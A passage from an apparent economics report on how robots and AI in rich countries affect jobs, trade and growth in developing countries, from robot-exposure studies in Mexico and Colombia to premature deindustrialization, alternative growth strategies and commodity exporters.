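If robots weld the cabinets, which Americans used to do, each machine still needs $60 of imported parts, and orders abroad rise to $7.4 million. If robots assemble the wires instead, each machine needs only $40 of imported parts, and orders fall to $4.9 million. As in the claims office example, sales would have to grow by half to make up for the lost wiring work.

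One factory's orders can also make automation's effect on poor countries look better than it is. Some of the factory's new customers used to buy from competitors, which may have imported even more of their parts.

Few companies seem to have closed a foreign plant and brought the work home. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) cites surveys in which about 4 per cent of manufacturers in several European countries had moved some production back between 2010 and 2012. Moving work abroad was much more common. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) includes one case of reshoring, in which the packaging company Group Phoenix moved production from Colombia to Virginia in 2016, investing $48.7 million to create 145 jobs, or about $336,000 per job. But a company can also expand at home when it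 would otherwise have expanded abroad. The poorer country then misses out on jobs it would have gained, and lists of plant closures don't include that loss.

### Counting robots across a border

Nobody records which American robot replaced which Mexican worker, so researchers estimate how many foreign robots each town competes with and call this the town's exposure to foreign robots. This measure is unrelated to the exposure scores that rate a job's tasks.

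*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) measures a Mexican town's exposure to American robots roughly as follows. Suppose American carmakers install 50,000 robots, and car imports from Mexico equal 4 per cent of the American industry's output. Faber treats 4 per cent of the robots, or 2,000, as competitors of Mexican export workers. A town with 1 per cent of Mexico's car-industry export workers is assigned 1 per cent of those robots, or 20. If 10,000 people work in the town, its exposure from the car industry is 2 robots per 1,000 workers. Faber does the same for every industry and adds up the results.

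The export workers in this calculation are those in maquiladoras, factories that import parts free of tariffs and assemble them for export. Faber uses their distribution in 1990, before robots were common, so that later job losses can't change the measure.

The causation could still be reversed, since American companies might buy robots because Mexican factories had run short of workers. Faber therefore uses robot purchases in nine European countries to predict American ones. Those countries buy little from Mexico, so when their carmakers also bought more robots, the likely reason is that robots had become better or cheaper.

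### Losses in Mexico and Colombia

Faber compared 1,805 local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. One more foreign robot per 1,000 workers lowered growth in the share of working-age people with private-sector jobs by 0.58 percentage points per decade. The count leaves out the self-employed. At the average level of exposure, this amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs over 25 years, or slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. Machine operators with little education lost the most.

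The timing fits the explanation, since Faber found no effect in the 1990s, when there were few robots, and a clear one after 2000. Exports and the number of export plants also fell, and the exposed areas had not been losing jobs before 1990. The national total is less certain than the local effect, because comparing towns shows how much worse the exposed ones did than the rest but misses any effect American robots had on all of them, such as cheaper imports. Even if the total of 270,000 jobs is right, it is only about 0.4 per cent of Mexico's working-age population.

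Artuc and colleagues studied the same two countries from 2004 to 2014, using export records for each Mexican municipality. They found that one more robot per 1,000 American workers reduced the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. Robots actually increased by about half that much, so the loss was closer to 3 per cent, in a decade when exports grew strongly.

Unlike Faber, they found no effect on the overall number of wage jobs. Manufacturing employment fell in areas where many jobs were easy to automate and rose elsewhere. Robots inside Mexico did reduce wage employment, but total employment stayed the same because more people became self-employed, day labourers or unpaid family workers. A country can therefore lose factory jobs to machines without a rise in unemployment.

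Colombia offers a cleaner test because it had only 124 robots of its own in 2016. Kugler and colleagues estimated from social security records that 70,000 new American robots eliminated between 63,000 and 100,000 formal Colombian jobs from 2011 to 2016. The effect was weaker in places with more informal work, and they suggest that informality may absorb some of the shock. But social security records cover only formal jobs, so they can't show what people earned after losing one.

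A newer version of the research makes the job losses look less certain. Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025), in *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, followed 2.9 million people who had formal jobs in 2009. By 2016, workers in highly exposed industries had earned about 1.4 per cent less than those in industries with low exposure, but they had not worked significantly fewer years. Those who moved to another industry or part of the country lost the most.

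The results differ partly because the two versions cover different people. A sample of people who already had jobs leaves out young people whom factories never hired. But this can't explain the whole difference, because job separations rose with exposure in the 2020 version and fell with it in the 2025 version. In the newer version, exports also fell mainly in the primary sector (farming and mining). American farms and mines use few industrial robots, so part of that fall may have another cause, such as growing American oil production.

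### More orders for parts

Studies that cover more countries often find that robots increase trade. *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers, 2020) examines trade between rich and poorer countries by industry over about two decades. When a rich country's industry had 10 per cent more robots relative to its workforce, it imported 6.1 per cent more from poorer countries and exported 11.8 per cent more to them. Most of the extra imports were parts and components.

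Bastos and colleagues describe this as a 5.7 per cent fall in net imports, but that figure is the difference between two percentages, not the amount by which poorer countries' trade balance worsened. For an industry that imports $100 million and exports $50 million, both flows rise by about $6 million, so the balance hardly changes.

Stapleton and Webb (2021), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They used the text of robot patents to identify which tasks robots had become able to do, and therefore which companies had a technical reason to buy them. Companies that adopted robots produced more, imported more from lower-income countries and opened more subsidiaries there. The estimated increase in imports is implausibly large, partly because many companies started from zero, so its direction is more informative than its size.

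The increase came from companies that had not yet bought much from lower-income countries. Finding and managing a foreign supplier has a fixed cost, and robots made some companies productive enough to afford it. Companies that already imported heavily from those countries did not buy more from them after adopting robots, and the share of their imports that came from those countries fell by 39 percentage points.

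Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023), in *North-South Trade*, distinguish robots abroad in an exporter's own industry from robots abroad in the industries that buy its products. A textile maker may lose orders when foreign textile mills automate but gain them when foreign car plants do, because cars need seat fabric. Using records from Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay for 2001 and 2007, they found that a 10 per cent increase in robots in the same industry was associated with about 0.4 per cent lower exports, and the same increase in buying industries with about 2.4 per cent higher exports. Only the gain is statistically solid. The loss becomes indistinguishable from zero once the data include companies that started or stopped exporting.

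### Why the results differ

| Study | Countries and period | Effect of robots in rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Faber | Mexico, 1990–2015 | Fewer exports, about 270,000 fewer jobs |
| Artuc and colleagues | Mexico, 2004–2014 | Slower export growth, no overall loss of wage jobs |
| Kugler and colleagues, 2020 | Colombia, 2011–2016 | 63,000 to 100,000 fewer formal jobs |
| Kugler and colleagues, 2025 | Colombia, 2009–2016 | Lower earnings, no significant fall in years worked |
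| Bastos and colleagues | Rich and poorer countries, about two decades | More trade in both directions |
| Stapleton and Webb | Spain, 1990–2016 | More imports from lower-income countries, except by companies already importing heavily |
| Baur and colleagues | Four Latin American countries, 2001–2007 | More exports to industries that buy parts, perhaps less within the same industry |

Existing trade links probably explain much of the disagreement. Mexico already did a lot of assembly for American companies, so there was plenty of Mexican work that robots in the United States could replace. Many Spanish companies had no production in poorer countries to bring home. Faber also notes that an earlier version of the study by Bastos and colleagues found no rise in imports for the United States alone.

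The studies also measure different things. Stapleton and Webb's main results describe what happens inside a company that buys robots. They point out that these companies may take customers from companies without them, which on average get a larger share of their imports from lower-income countries. Total orders from those countries could therefore fall even if every company with robots imports more. Research on local labour markets includes those lost orders but leaves out benefits that reach the whole country.

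Selling parts rather than finished goods offers poor countries only limited protection from automation in rich ones. Artuc and colleagues found that Mexico's exports of intermediate goods fell along with its exports of consumer goods, while its exports of raw materials were unaffected. A supplier gains when its customers automate their own work, but loses when robots can make the part.

The evidence that Mexico lost exports is stronger than the evidence that it lost jobs. Ripani, Soler and colleagues (2020), in *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean*, report that employment rose in Mexico as American factories automated, while it fell in Colombia and Brazil. Brookings' *Are robots in Michigan destroying jobs in Chihuahua* argues that Mexico may suffer more from being slow to adopt new technology than from foreign robots. That may be true of its exports, but Artuc and colleagues'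 results suggest that a country's own robots can eliminate more wage jobs than foreign ones do, so a government may be able to keep export orders and still lose jobs.

None of these studies covers a low-income country. A country with almost no export factories has few orders to lose, so the main question is whether new factories will arrive. The Spanish results give some reason for hope, since robots led companies to look for their first suppliers in poorer countries. But the results don't show whether those companies would choose Malawi over Morocco or China.

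### Why shirts are harder than cars

Clothing is often the first thing a poor country's factories export, but clothing makers have used few robots. Among the Spanish manufacturers, textiles and clothing was one of the least automated industries, along with leather and footwear. The results from Mexico, where cars and electronics matter much more, are therefore a poor guide to Bangladesh.

A car door keeps its shape, so a robot that has located one corner can calculate where the other parts are. Cloth folds, stretches, slips and sticks to the piece underneath. To attach a sleeve, a worker joins two curved edges of different shapes and keeps adjusting the cloth with her fingers as it passes under the needle. The next order may use a thinner fabric and a different pattern.

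Most automation avoids this problem. Machines cut stacks of cloth, knit whole panels, and sew buttonholes or pockets after a worker has put the pieces in place. In 2016, the American start-up Sewbo got a robot to sew a T-shirt by first stiffening the cloth with a plastic that dissolves in water. The stiffened cloth behaved more like sheet metal, but the method added steps before and after sewing. Machines can do more of the work on flat, simple products such as towels and mats.

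Reshoring that companies announce does not always last. Adidas, for example, built two highly automated "Speedfactories", in Germany and the United States, to make 500,000 pairs of shoes a year. According to Faber, they employed about 160 people, compared with more than 1,000 at a typical factory in a country with cheap labour. In 2019, Adidas announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia.

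AI Frontiers repeats a prediction that up to 60 per cent of Bangladesh's garment jobs could disappear within 15 years. That would require a sharp break with this history. Employment would have to fall by about 6 per cent a year. If orders grew by 4 per cent a year, output per worker would have to grow by almost 11 per cent a year and end up 4.5 times as high. Better cutting and knitting machines can't achieve that while people still do most of the sewing. The prediction therefore depends on engineers building machines that can handle cloth, and on those machines becoming cheaper than Bangladeshi workers soon afterwards.

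It also leaves open where the machines would be. Bangladesh would lose wages either way, but it would keep its export revenue if the machines were in Dhaka rather than Ohio.

### What a robot has to cost

Suppose engineers do build a robot that can sew. Its yearly cost includes a share of the purchase price, interest, maintenance and power. A buyer also has to pay for installation and programming, which add 40 to 150 per cent to the price of an industrial robot according to an estimate that Faber cites. If the total upfront cost is *P*, the interest rate is *r* and the robot lasts *n* years, the yearly payment is

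*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

In this invented example, the robot lasts ten years. It runs for 6,000 hours a year at 70 per cent of a person's speed, so it does 4,200 hours of human work a year. That replaces 2.2 American workers, who each work 1,900 hours a year, or 1.75 workers in the poor country, who each work 2,400.

| Invented example | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $50,000 | $50,000 |
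| Installation and programming | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Interest rate | 5% | 15% |
| Yearly payment | $13,000 | $24,900 |
| Maintenance and power | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| **Yearly cost of the robot** | **$23,000** | **$37,900** |
| Yearly wage of one worker | $45,000 | $2,400 |
| **Wages the robot saves** | **$99,000** | **$4,200** |

Buying the robot already makes financial sense for an American factory, but not for one in the poor country, where the robot costs nine times as much as the workers it replaces.

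For reshoring, the important comparison is between the cost of a robot in the rich country and the cost of workers in the poor one. If shipping, tariffs and delays add $2,000 to the cost of the shirts one worker sews in a year, buyers pay $4,400 for that work, or $7,700 for the work of 1.75 people. A robot that does the same work for $23,000 a year would have to cost two-thirds less to compete.

If robot costs halved every three years, that would take a little under five years. It would take about nine and a half years for a robot to become cheaper than workers in the poor country's own factories, at $2,400. In the years between, factories abroad could use robots to take the orders, while local factories' only reason to automate would be to keep their customers. They might lose those customers even if they automated, because their robots would cost more to finance and install.

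Tariffs would speed up automation, and rules against offshore call centres could too. If a new tariff raised the extra cost per worker from $2,000 to $5,000, the American robot could compete at $12,950 a year, so its cost would have to fall by only 44 per cent.

### From robot arms to general-purpose robots

Each robot in these studies did a narrow job that engineers had programmed. A general-purpose robot would learn new tasks from instructions or examples, so it could do work that changes too often to be worth programming a robot to do.

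To sew clothes, such a robot would have to be very reliable, because a shirt takes many steps in a row. If a shirt needed 20 steps and a robot succeeded at each 96 per cent of the time, it would finish only 44 per cent of shirts without a mistake. To get 99 per cent of them right, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.95 per cent of the time.

A robot that learns new tasks this way could also be cheaper to set up. If AI cut the cost of installation and programming from $50,000 to $10,000 in the example, the American robot's yearly cost would fall from $23,000 to about $17,800. That is still more than twice the yearly cost at which it could compete with the imported shirts. Closing the gap would require cheaper hardware, lower maintenance costs or faster work.

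If capable robots become that cheap, the studies that found more trade will be a worse guide than those that found less. Robots made Spanish companies more productive, but some tasks still needed people, so the companies bought more from abroad. Latin American suppliers gained when car plants automated because the plants still needed parts their robots didn't make. Robots that could also make the parts would remove that reason to import. Rich countries would still need cotton, copper and other materials from poor ones, but much less of the labour that turns them into goods.

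## Whether export-led development was already closing, and what could replace it

How much AI can reduce poor countries' prospects for growth depends on how much they could still have gained from manufacturing. In most developing countries outside Asia, manufacturing's share of jobs was falling well before today's AI, at incomes far below those at which Britain and Sweden began to deindustrialize. If the export-led route to development was already closing, AI does less damage than the pessimistic view suggests, but poor countries need another way to grow in either case.

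### What factories did for South Korea

In 1960, about 60 per cent of South Korean workers farmed. By 2022, the country's income per person had caught up with Britain's, according to *Industrial Development* (Amodio, Poschke and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on industrialization. Textile mills could hire people straight from the fields because the work needed little schooling, and a mill worker produced more than a farmer with a small plot.

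Customers at home could not have kept many factories busy. Suppose 25 million people each buy two shirts a year, and one worker makes 5,000. Ten thousand workers could make all the shirts the country buys. To employ half a million, the factories would have to make 2.5 billion shirts a year and export 98 per cent of them. Uy and colleagues, whose research Amodio and colleagues review, modelled South Korea from 1971 to 2005 and found that the same productivity gains without trade would not have produced the actual rise in factory employment.

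Exports also earned the foreign currency needed to buy machines from abroad. A country can otherwise get that currency only by borrowing it or receiving it from investors, donors or migrants. South Korea ran trade deficits in the 1960s and borrowed to import equipment, then later repaid the loans from its export surpluses.

South Korea's government helped firms sell abroad by setting up an agency in 1962 to find buyers and by removing tariffs on imported inputs for export goods. For about seven years in the 1970s, it also steered cheap credit to heavy industries such as shipbuilding, chemicals and machinery. Choi and Levchenko found that firms with this support still benefited nearly 30 years after it ended. They estimate that the policy raised national welfare by 3 to 4 per cent, which is large for one policy but small compared with the country's total growth.

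### What firms and workers learn by exporting

Learning by exporting means a firm becomes more productive because it sells abroad. Foreign buyers may demand better quality, and large orders can justify better machines. The effect is hard to prove because firms that are already productive are more likely to export. Some of the better evidence comes from Costa Rica, where local firms that began to supply multinationals had lasting gains in jobs, sales and productivity. In Vietnam, a trade agreement with the United States drew workers from tiny informal businesses into formal firms.

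Rodrik found in earlier work that formal factories in poor countries close 2 to 3 per cent of their productivity gap with the leaders each year, even in countries not catching up overall. At that rate, half the gap disappears in 23 to 35 years. But Herrendorf and colleagues found no such catch-up once they included the self-employed and informal workshops, and Amodio and colleagues note that country studies by Diao, Kruse and their co-authors are consistent with this. A country therefore can't count on catching up just because more of its people work in manufacturing.

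Factory jobs can also discourage schooling. When export industries expanded in Mexico between 1986 and 2000, roughly one student dropped out for every 25 new jobs, because staying in school meant giving up factory pay.

### An earlier and lower peak

Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, used data on 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. As a country grows richer, manufacturing's share of jobs first rises and then falls, in the shape of an upside-down U. Leaving aside an adjustment for population, Rodrik fitted the curve

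share = *c* + *b* × ln(*y*) − *d* × (ln(*y*))^2

where *y* is income per person and *c* differs for each country. The share peaks where ln(*y*) = *b*/(2*d*). When Rodrik let *b* and *d* change after 1990, the peak moved.

| Estimated peak (incomes in 1990 dollars) | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing's share of jobs | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per person at that peak | $12,088 | $4,447 |
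| Manufacturing's share of output | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income per person at that peak | $49,021 | $22,026 |

The output figures are rougher because they extend the curve to incomes that few countries had reached. For jobs, the peak is only slightly lower than in the earlier period but comes at about a third of the income. In individual countries, Rodrik found that the peak came at incomes of around $14,000 in Britain, Sweden and Italy, and around $700 in India and many African countries.

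Asia was the exception. After allowing for income and population, manufacturing's share of jobs there did not fall, and its share of output rose. The share of jobs fell most in Latin America, where it was 13.1 percentage points lower after 2000 than in the 1950s. In sub-Saharan Africa, which had fewer factories to begin with, the fall since the 1960s was 3.5 points, and it disappears if the sample includes Mauritius, a successful exporter. The published version, *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2016), links these differences to the shift of world manufacturing towards East Asia, particularly China.

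Özçelik and Özmen (2023), in *Premature deindustrialisation*, looked at output instead of jobs and also found the pattern everywhere in the developing world except East Asia, but Africa was the worst affected. More trade was associated with less manufacturing in the poorer group of countries, but with more manufacturing in Latin America and East Asia, where factories have closer links to multinational supply chains. Opening to trade is therefore not enough for a country to industrialize.

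### How technology and trade each produce the pattern

Technology alone can shrink factory employment. Suppose a country doesn't trade, and 20 of every 100 workers make goods while 80 provide services. Output per factory worker then doubles, so goods become half as expensive relative to services. People buy more goods, but not twice as many. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5, the ratio of goods to services rises by 41 per cent. Factories then need only 15 workers, although they produce 50 per cent more. This is roughly what happened in rich countries, where manufacturing lost jobs much faster than it lost output.

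A small country that trades is different because its factories can sell more abroad without lowering the world price. Higher productivity at home therefore leads them to hire. In Rodrik's model, manufacturing's share of jobs in such a country grows if this sum is positive:

productivity growth in factories − productivity growth elsewhere + change in the relative world price of manufactured goods

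If factory productivity grows by 4 per cent a year, productivity elsewhere grows by 1 per cent, and the relative price of manufactured goods falls by 2 per cent, the result is +1 (4 − 1 − 2) and factories gain workers. If factory productivity grows by only 2 per cent, the result is −1 and they lose workers. Technical progress abroad pushes the price down, so a country can lose factory jobs because of machines used elsewhere. Many developing countries had also built industries behind high tariffs in the 1950s and 1960s, and these lost customers to imports when the tariffs came down.

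Sposi and colleagues tried to measure the two causes together. In their model, as Amodio and colleagues describe it, faster technical progress in manufacturing than in services would make manufacturing peak earlier even without trade. Trade strengthens this effect and concentrates manufacturing in fewer countries, because a small group of exporters supplies the rest. In the data, too, manufacturing's share of output varies more between countries than it used to.

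Huneeus and Rogerson emphasize farming more. If farm productivity grows slowly, people leave the land late, when more of the new jobs are in services. So a country with many subsistence farmers might increase factory employment by making its farms more productive.

### The jobs that disappeared

*Premature Deindustrialization through the Lens of Occupations* (Kunst, 2019) used household surveys and censuses from 125 countries between 1960 and 2014 to find out which factory jobs had disappeared.

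| Manufacturing workers as a share of all workers | Highest estimated share, up to 1990 | Highest estimated share, after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Labourers | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Clerks | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Craft workers | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| All manufacturing | 15.9% | 16.2% |

The rows don't add up to the total because each group peaks at a different income. The total also casts doubt on Rodrik's finding that the peak is now lower as well as earlier. In this larger sample it comes earlier, at an income of $5,000 instead of $18,700 in 2011 dollars, but the peak itself is no lower.

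The change in the kind of work matters more for informal workers. Machine operators and labourers had little schooling, yet 84 per cent of them worked for a wage, compared with 57 per cent of people outside manufacturing and 62 per cent of craft workers in manufacturing. These jobs could take someone from a farm into formal employment. In the earliest surveys from 12 countries, people who had not finished primary school earned about a third more in manufacturing than elsewhere, but this advantage later shrank in ten of the countries.

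Kunst attributes the job losses to computer-controlled machines because the jobs that disappeared consist largely of routine tasks. Craft workers fit this account imperfectly. Their tasks score as more routine than machine operators' tasks, but their jobs followed the same pattern before and after 1990. Kunst attributes this to older machines, which had been replacing craft workers all along.

### Signs that the route was still open

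Premature deindustrialization has so far mainly affected middle-income countries. Low-income countries escaped these losses, and some gained factory jobs. Kunst estimates that at incomes below about $9,000, manufacturing employed a larger share of workers after 1990 than before. Cambodia and Ethiopia had some of the biggest increases in machine operators, labourers and clerks. A country's first modern factories replace craft workshops and need many unskilled workers, and machines make those workers unnecessary only later.

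Haraguchi and colleagues are more hopeful still. They argue that poorer countries lost ground mainly because China entered the world market, so work should become available as China moves into more advanced industries. Kunst doubts this, because China bought more than a third of the industrial robots sold worldwide in 2017 and could automate its simpler work instead of giving it up. AI could settle the disagreement in Kunst's favor by lowering the cost of robots in Guangdong, which would give a Chinese shoe company less reason to open a factory in Ethiopia.

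More manufacturing jobs don't always mean better ones. In Ethiopia and Tanzania, Diao and colleagues found that large factories became more productive but hired few people, while small workshops hired many without becoming more productive. Suppose large factories employ 200 people who each produce $10,000 a year, and workshops employ 800 who each produce $1,000. If output per worker doubles in the factories and employment doubles in the workshops, manufacturing gains 800 jobs, all in workshops where each worker still produces $1,000 a year. Average output per worker across manufacturing rises by only 11 per cent.

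But the two kinds of firm may depend on each other. In newer research in Ethiopia, Amodio and colleagues find that employment in small informal firms rises when industrial jobs increase. One plausible reason is that factory workers spend their wages on meals and tailoring nearby. If so, a factory that hires few people would also support few of these informal jobs.

### What is left for AI to take

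Manufacturing employs 22 per cent of workers in Vietnam but only 7.4 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026). An African country with 20 million workers and the regional average would therefore have about 1.5 million in manufacturing. If AI keeps that share from rising, the country misses out on 2.3 million jobs if it would otherwise have reached Rodrik's newer peak of 18.9 per cent, or 320,000 if it would have stalled at 9 per cent.

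The second figure may be closer for many countries, given how early African manufacturing has tended to peak. According to a blog post by the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, Rodrik now holds that factories no longer work as a general strategy. The post adds that Vietnam, Bangladesh and parts of East Africa may still get another generation of growth from them. AI with capable robots could do the most damage in those places.

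If robots elsewhere made the relative price of manufactured goods fall by 5 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, a poor country's factories would need productivity growth three points higher just to keep their share of workers. They could try to achieve that by buying robots, but Rodrik's formula would then overestimate employment, because it assumes that better technology makes each worker more productive without replacing anyone.

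Rodrik doubted in 2015 that services, the expected fallback, could replace manufacturing as a source of growth. Finance and information technology are productive and sell abroad, but they need educated workers. Most other services either improve slowly or depend on local customers, so they can't grow much faster than local incomes. AI makes this worse by threatening call centres, one of the few service exports that hire people without years of training.

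### Raising productivity in services at home

A replacement for export factories has to employ people with little schooling and bring in foreign currency. None of the main proposals clearly does both on a large scale.

| Strategy | Who gets the work | Where foreign currency comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export factories | Mostly people with little schooling | Goods sold abroad | South Korea, Taiwan, China, Vietnam |
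| Better domestic services | Shop, care and hospitality workers | Very little, except from tourism | Past growth in India and Brazil, few well-tested policies |
| Green industry | Fairly few people | Processed minerals and clean energy | Early results from Indonesia |
| Skilled service exports | Mostly educated people in cities | Services sold abroad | Good for some cities, little sign of mass employment |
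| FII Institute plan | Builders, teachers, nurses and others | Commodities, services and workers abroad | A sketch that no country has tried as a whole |

Rodrik and Stiglitz propose combining green industry with better domestic services, such as shops, restaurants and care, which already employ most people outside farming. Governments would help these businesses with tailored training, local infrastructure and technology designed to assist workers. AI that can only do office work could supply some of that help, for example with bookkeeping or stock control, without replacing the people who cook or serve.

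There is some evidence that such services can drive growth. Fan and colleagues attribute about a third of the rise in Indian living standards between 1987 and 2011 to more productive services, though most of the gain went to richer people in cities. In Kenya, consumer services created almost all the new formal jobs in small towns and rural areas between 2015 and 2024. The evidence on policy is weaker. Rodrik and Sandhu describe 20 programmes to raise service productivity, many of them successful, but Amodio and colleagues point out that not all were rigorously evaluated.

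Higher productivity can also destroy service jobs, as in the claims office, if sales don't grow enough. When the American retailer Walmart expanded in Mexico, it displaced local shops. Shoppers gained more from lower prices and greater choice than those shops lost, but the gains were 50 per cent larger for the richest households than for the poorest. A woman with an unlicensed soap stall would more likely compete with such a chain than work for it.

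Domestic services also do little to pay for imports. If households spend 30 cents of each extra dollar on foreign goods, raising incomes by $1 billion through better services adds $300 million to the import bill. Unless exports grow as well, the country has to borrow the money or let its currency fall, which makes imported fuel and medicine more expensive.

Green industry is meant to help fill that gap. Indonesia stopped exporting raw nickel ore in 2014, and foreign companies responded by investing in plants to process it for steel and batteries. Exports of processed nickel rose, and more of the value stayed in the country. Amodio and colleagues think it is too early to tell what happened to wages and employment overall. These plants use a lot of capital, so a country could succeed in green industry and still have most of its people in informal work.

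### Exporting skilled services

Software, design, accounting and similar services earn dollars without a port or a large factory. Hjort and Poulsen found that new firms opened and employment rose when fast internet cables reached Africa. But businesses selling these services cluster in big cities and mainly hire graduates, which makes them a poor match for sub-Saharan Africa, where only about 30 per cent of children finish upper-secondary school.

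Advanced AI would also threaten these remote jobs. The FII Institute is inconsistent about this. It expects AI to close off back-office work as a path to development, but also counts on outsourcing to remain a meaningful source of export earnings.

Its better candidates are tourism and entertainment, where customers may care about the place or the performer. Tourism employs people without degrees and brings in foreign currency, but some of that money leaves again to pay for imports. In Croatia, imports make up 54 per cent of the tourism industry's inputs once suppliers' own purchases are included.

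The figures for entertainment are less impressive than they look. Nigeria's film industry adds $1.4 billion a year to the economy and supports more than a million jobs, which is less than $1,400 per job. India's film industry sold $1.36 billion of cinema tickets in 2024, but these were domestic sales, which bring in no foreign currency. The institute argues that AI will help creative workers because more than 80 per cent of them already use it. That shows the tools are popular, but it is not evidence of what happens to creative workers' pay when anyone can make a film or song cheaply.

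### Commodities, public jobs and workers abroad

The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, offers the most complete plan. It accepts that output and employment will grow in different sectors. Farms, mines and factories that process raw materials would use AI to produce and export more with fewer people. Most new jobs would be in construction, health care, education and other services, many of them paid for by the government. The institute calls this a sketch that still needs proper modelling.

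Africa could be short of 6.1 million health workers by 2030, according to a World Health Organization projection that the institute cites. But a shortage creates jobs only if somebody can pay the salaries. An export factory pays wages directly from its sales to foreign customers. Under this plan, the government first has to collect money from a mining company and then spend it on teachers and nurses.

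Suppose AI raises a country's mining output by $1 billion a year, and the government collects 40 per cent of that. If a teacher or nurse costs $4,000 a year, including supplies, the $400 million pays for 100,000 posts, or 1 per cent of a workforce of 10 million. The teachers' and nurses' spending would support other work nearby, but the government would need ten times as much revenue to employ a tenth of the workforce this way.

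Construction, which the institute expects to be the biggest employer in many African countries, depends less on public salaries and is safe from AI that can only do office work. The institute considers construction hard to automate because every site is different, but general-purpose robots could learn to handle those differences. Low wages would probably protect builders' jobs for longer than the difficulty of automating the work.

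Workers abroad are the plan's other source of money. They send money to their families, and publicly trained doctors, nurses, teachers and engineers would also pay a surtax on their foreign earnings until they had repaid the cost of their training. The host country would have to admit these workers and help collect the tax. Japan has admitted only a few thousand nurses and care workers from the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam under agreements that began in 2008, and only about 7 per cent of the nurse candidates passed its licensing exam, the Center for Global Development reports. Germany issued around 200,000 work visas in the first year after it relaxed its rules.

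The surtax would help repay large loans for education. The institute cites a model of a typical low-income African country in which government debt climbs to about 120 per cent of output in the 2040s and falls to zero by 2063. With the loans, the economy grows by 8 per cent a year for forty years instead of 4.7 per cent, which would leave it about three and a half times as large as growth at the slower rate would.

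The loans pay for themselves only if the government can tax what graduates earn. The institute assumes that each extra year of school raises earnings by 12 per cent. For a worker on $2,000 a year, that is $240, of which a 15 per cent income tax would collect $36. Over a 40-year career, $36 a year can repay a loan of about $620 at 5 per cent interest, or $350 at 10 per cent. If four in five graduates end up in informal work and pay no income tax, the loan that can be repaid at 5 per cent drops to about $125 per graduate, although the government would recover a little more through sales taxes. If AI became able to do the graduates' work before the country had repaid its creditors, the country would still owe the money but would no longer have the extra earnings to tax.

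## Whether commodity exporters gain or lose

Many poor countries export mostly minerals, oil or crops, so AI could change what they earn by changing commodity prices, even without replacing any of their workers. Plans to pay teachers and nurses out of mining revenue also depend on those prices.

AI could push those prices up by raising demand, or down by helping factories waste less and chemists find substitutes.

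### When using less makes an exporter poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz have a second model, for a country that lives by exporting natural resources. Rich countries combine *N* units of these resources with *L* units of skilled labour. World output is

*Y* = *L*^*g* × *N*^(1 − *g*)

Skilled workers receive a share *g* of world income and the exporter receives the rest. The price of one unit of the resource, which is also the exporter's terms of trade, is therefore

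*p* = (1 − *g*) × *Y*/*N*

AI raises *g* when it lets skilled labour replace materials, for example when engineers use AI to design a lighter part. Firms adopt the new method if resources are scarce enough, meaning *N*/*L* is below 1 in the model's units.

Suppose the ratio of the commodity supply to the number of skilled workers, *N*/*L*, is 0.1, and skilled workers' share of income, *g*, rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Output per skilled worker rises 12 per cent, from 0.1^0.2 = 0.631 to 0.1^0.15 = 0.708. But the exporter's share of income falls from 20 to 15 per cent, so the commodity's price falls 16 per cent, from 1.262 to 1.062. Skilled workers earn 19 per cent more.

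Under Proposition 1, a small rise in *g* makes the exporter poorer whenever *N*/*L* is above e^(−1/(1 − *g*)). When *g* is 0.8, that threshold is 0.0067, so the exporter loses unless the resource is extremely scarce. This is because if the exporter's share of income falls by a quarter, world output has to rise by a third to keep the resource's price the same, and saving some materials rarely raises output that much.

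A share of 20 per cent is high, since Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income. A lower share makes a loss even more likely, because saving on something that costs little adds little to output, leaving almost nothing to offset the exporter's smaller share.

Proposition 2 covers countries that have skilled workers as well as resources. If *n* is the world's ratio of resources to skilled labour, a country loses when its own ratio is above

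*n* × [1 − *g* ln(*n*)] / [1 + (1 − *g*) ln(*n*)]

With *n* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.8, this comes to 0.53, about five times the world average. An oil exporter with few graduates could easily be above the limit. An exporter with many engineers and doctors might gain overall, because those workers' pay rises.

### If machines can do all the work

The result is very different if machines can replace workers completely but still need metal, energy and land. The cost of a machine then sets the wage, as with the sewing robot, and resource owners collect the long-run gains.

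Suppose world output grows tenfold, the supply of resources stays fixed and resource owners still receive 5 per cent of income. Each unit of a resource then sells for ten times as much, while the wage stays the same. A country with copper but no factories would be much better off than a country in the opposite position. Land would also become more valuable, which would help farmers who own their fields and hurt those who rent.

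But machines can replace resources too, as solar panels replace oil. If they replaced a resource completely, their cost would limit its price, and the long-run gains would go to workers instead. In every version, whether an exporter gains depends on how fast the world economy grows and how much of world income still goes to the resource.

### Nitrate and rubber

Chile's nitrate industry shows how a synthetic substitute can badly hurt a commodity exporter. In the decades before the First World War, Chile supplied most of the world's nitrate, which was used for fertilizer and explosives. Export taxes on nitrate brought in about half of the government's revenue. In 1909, the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia, another source of nitrogen, from air and hydrogen, and a German factory began large-scale production in 1913.

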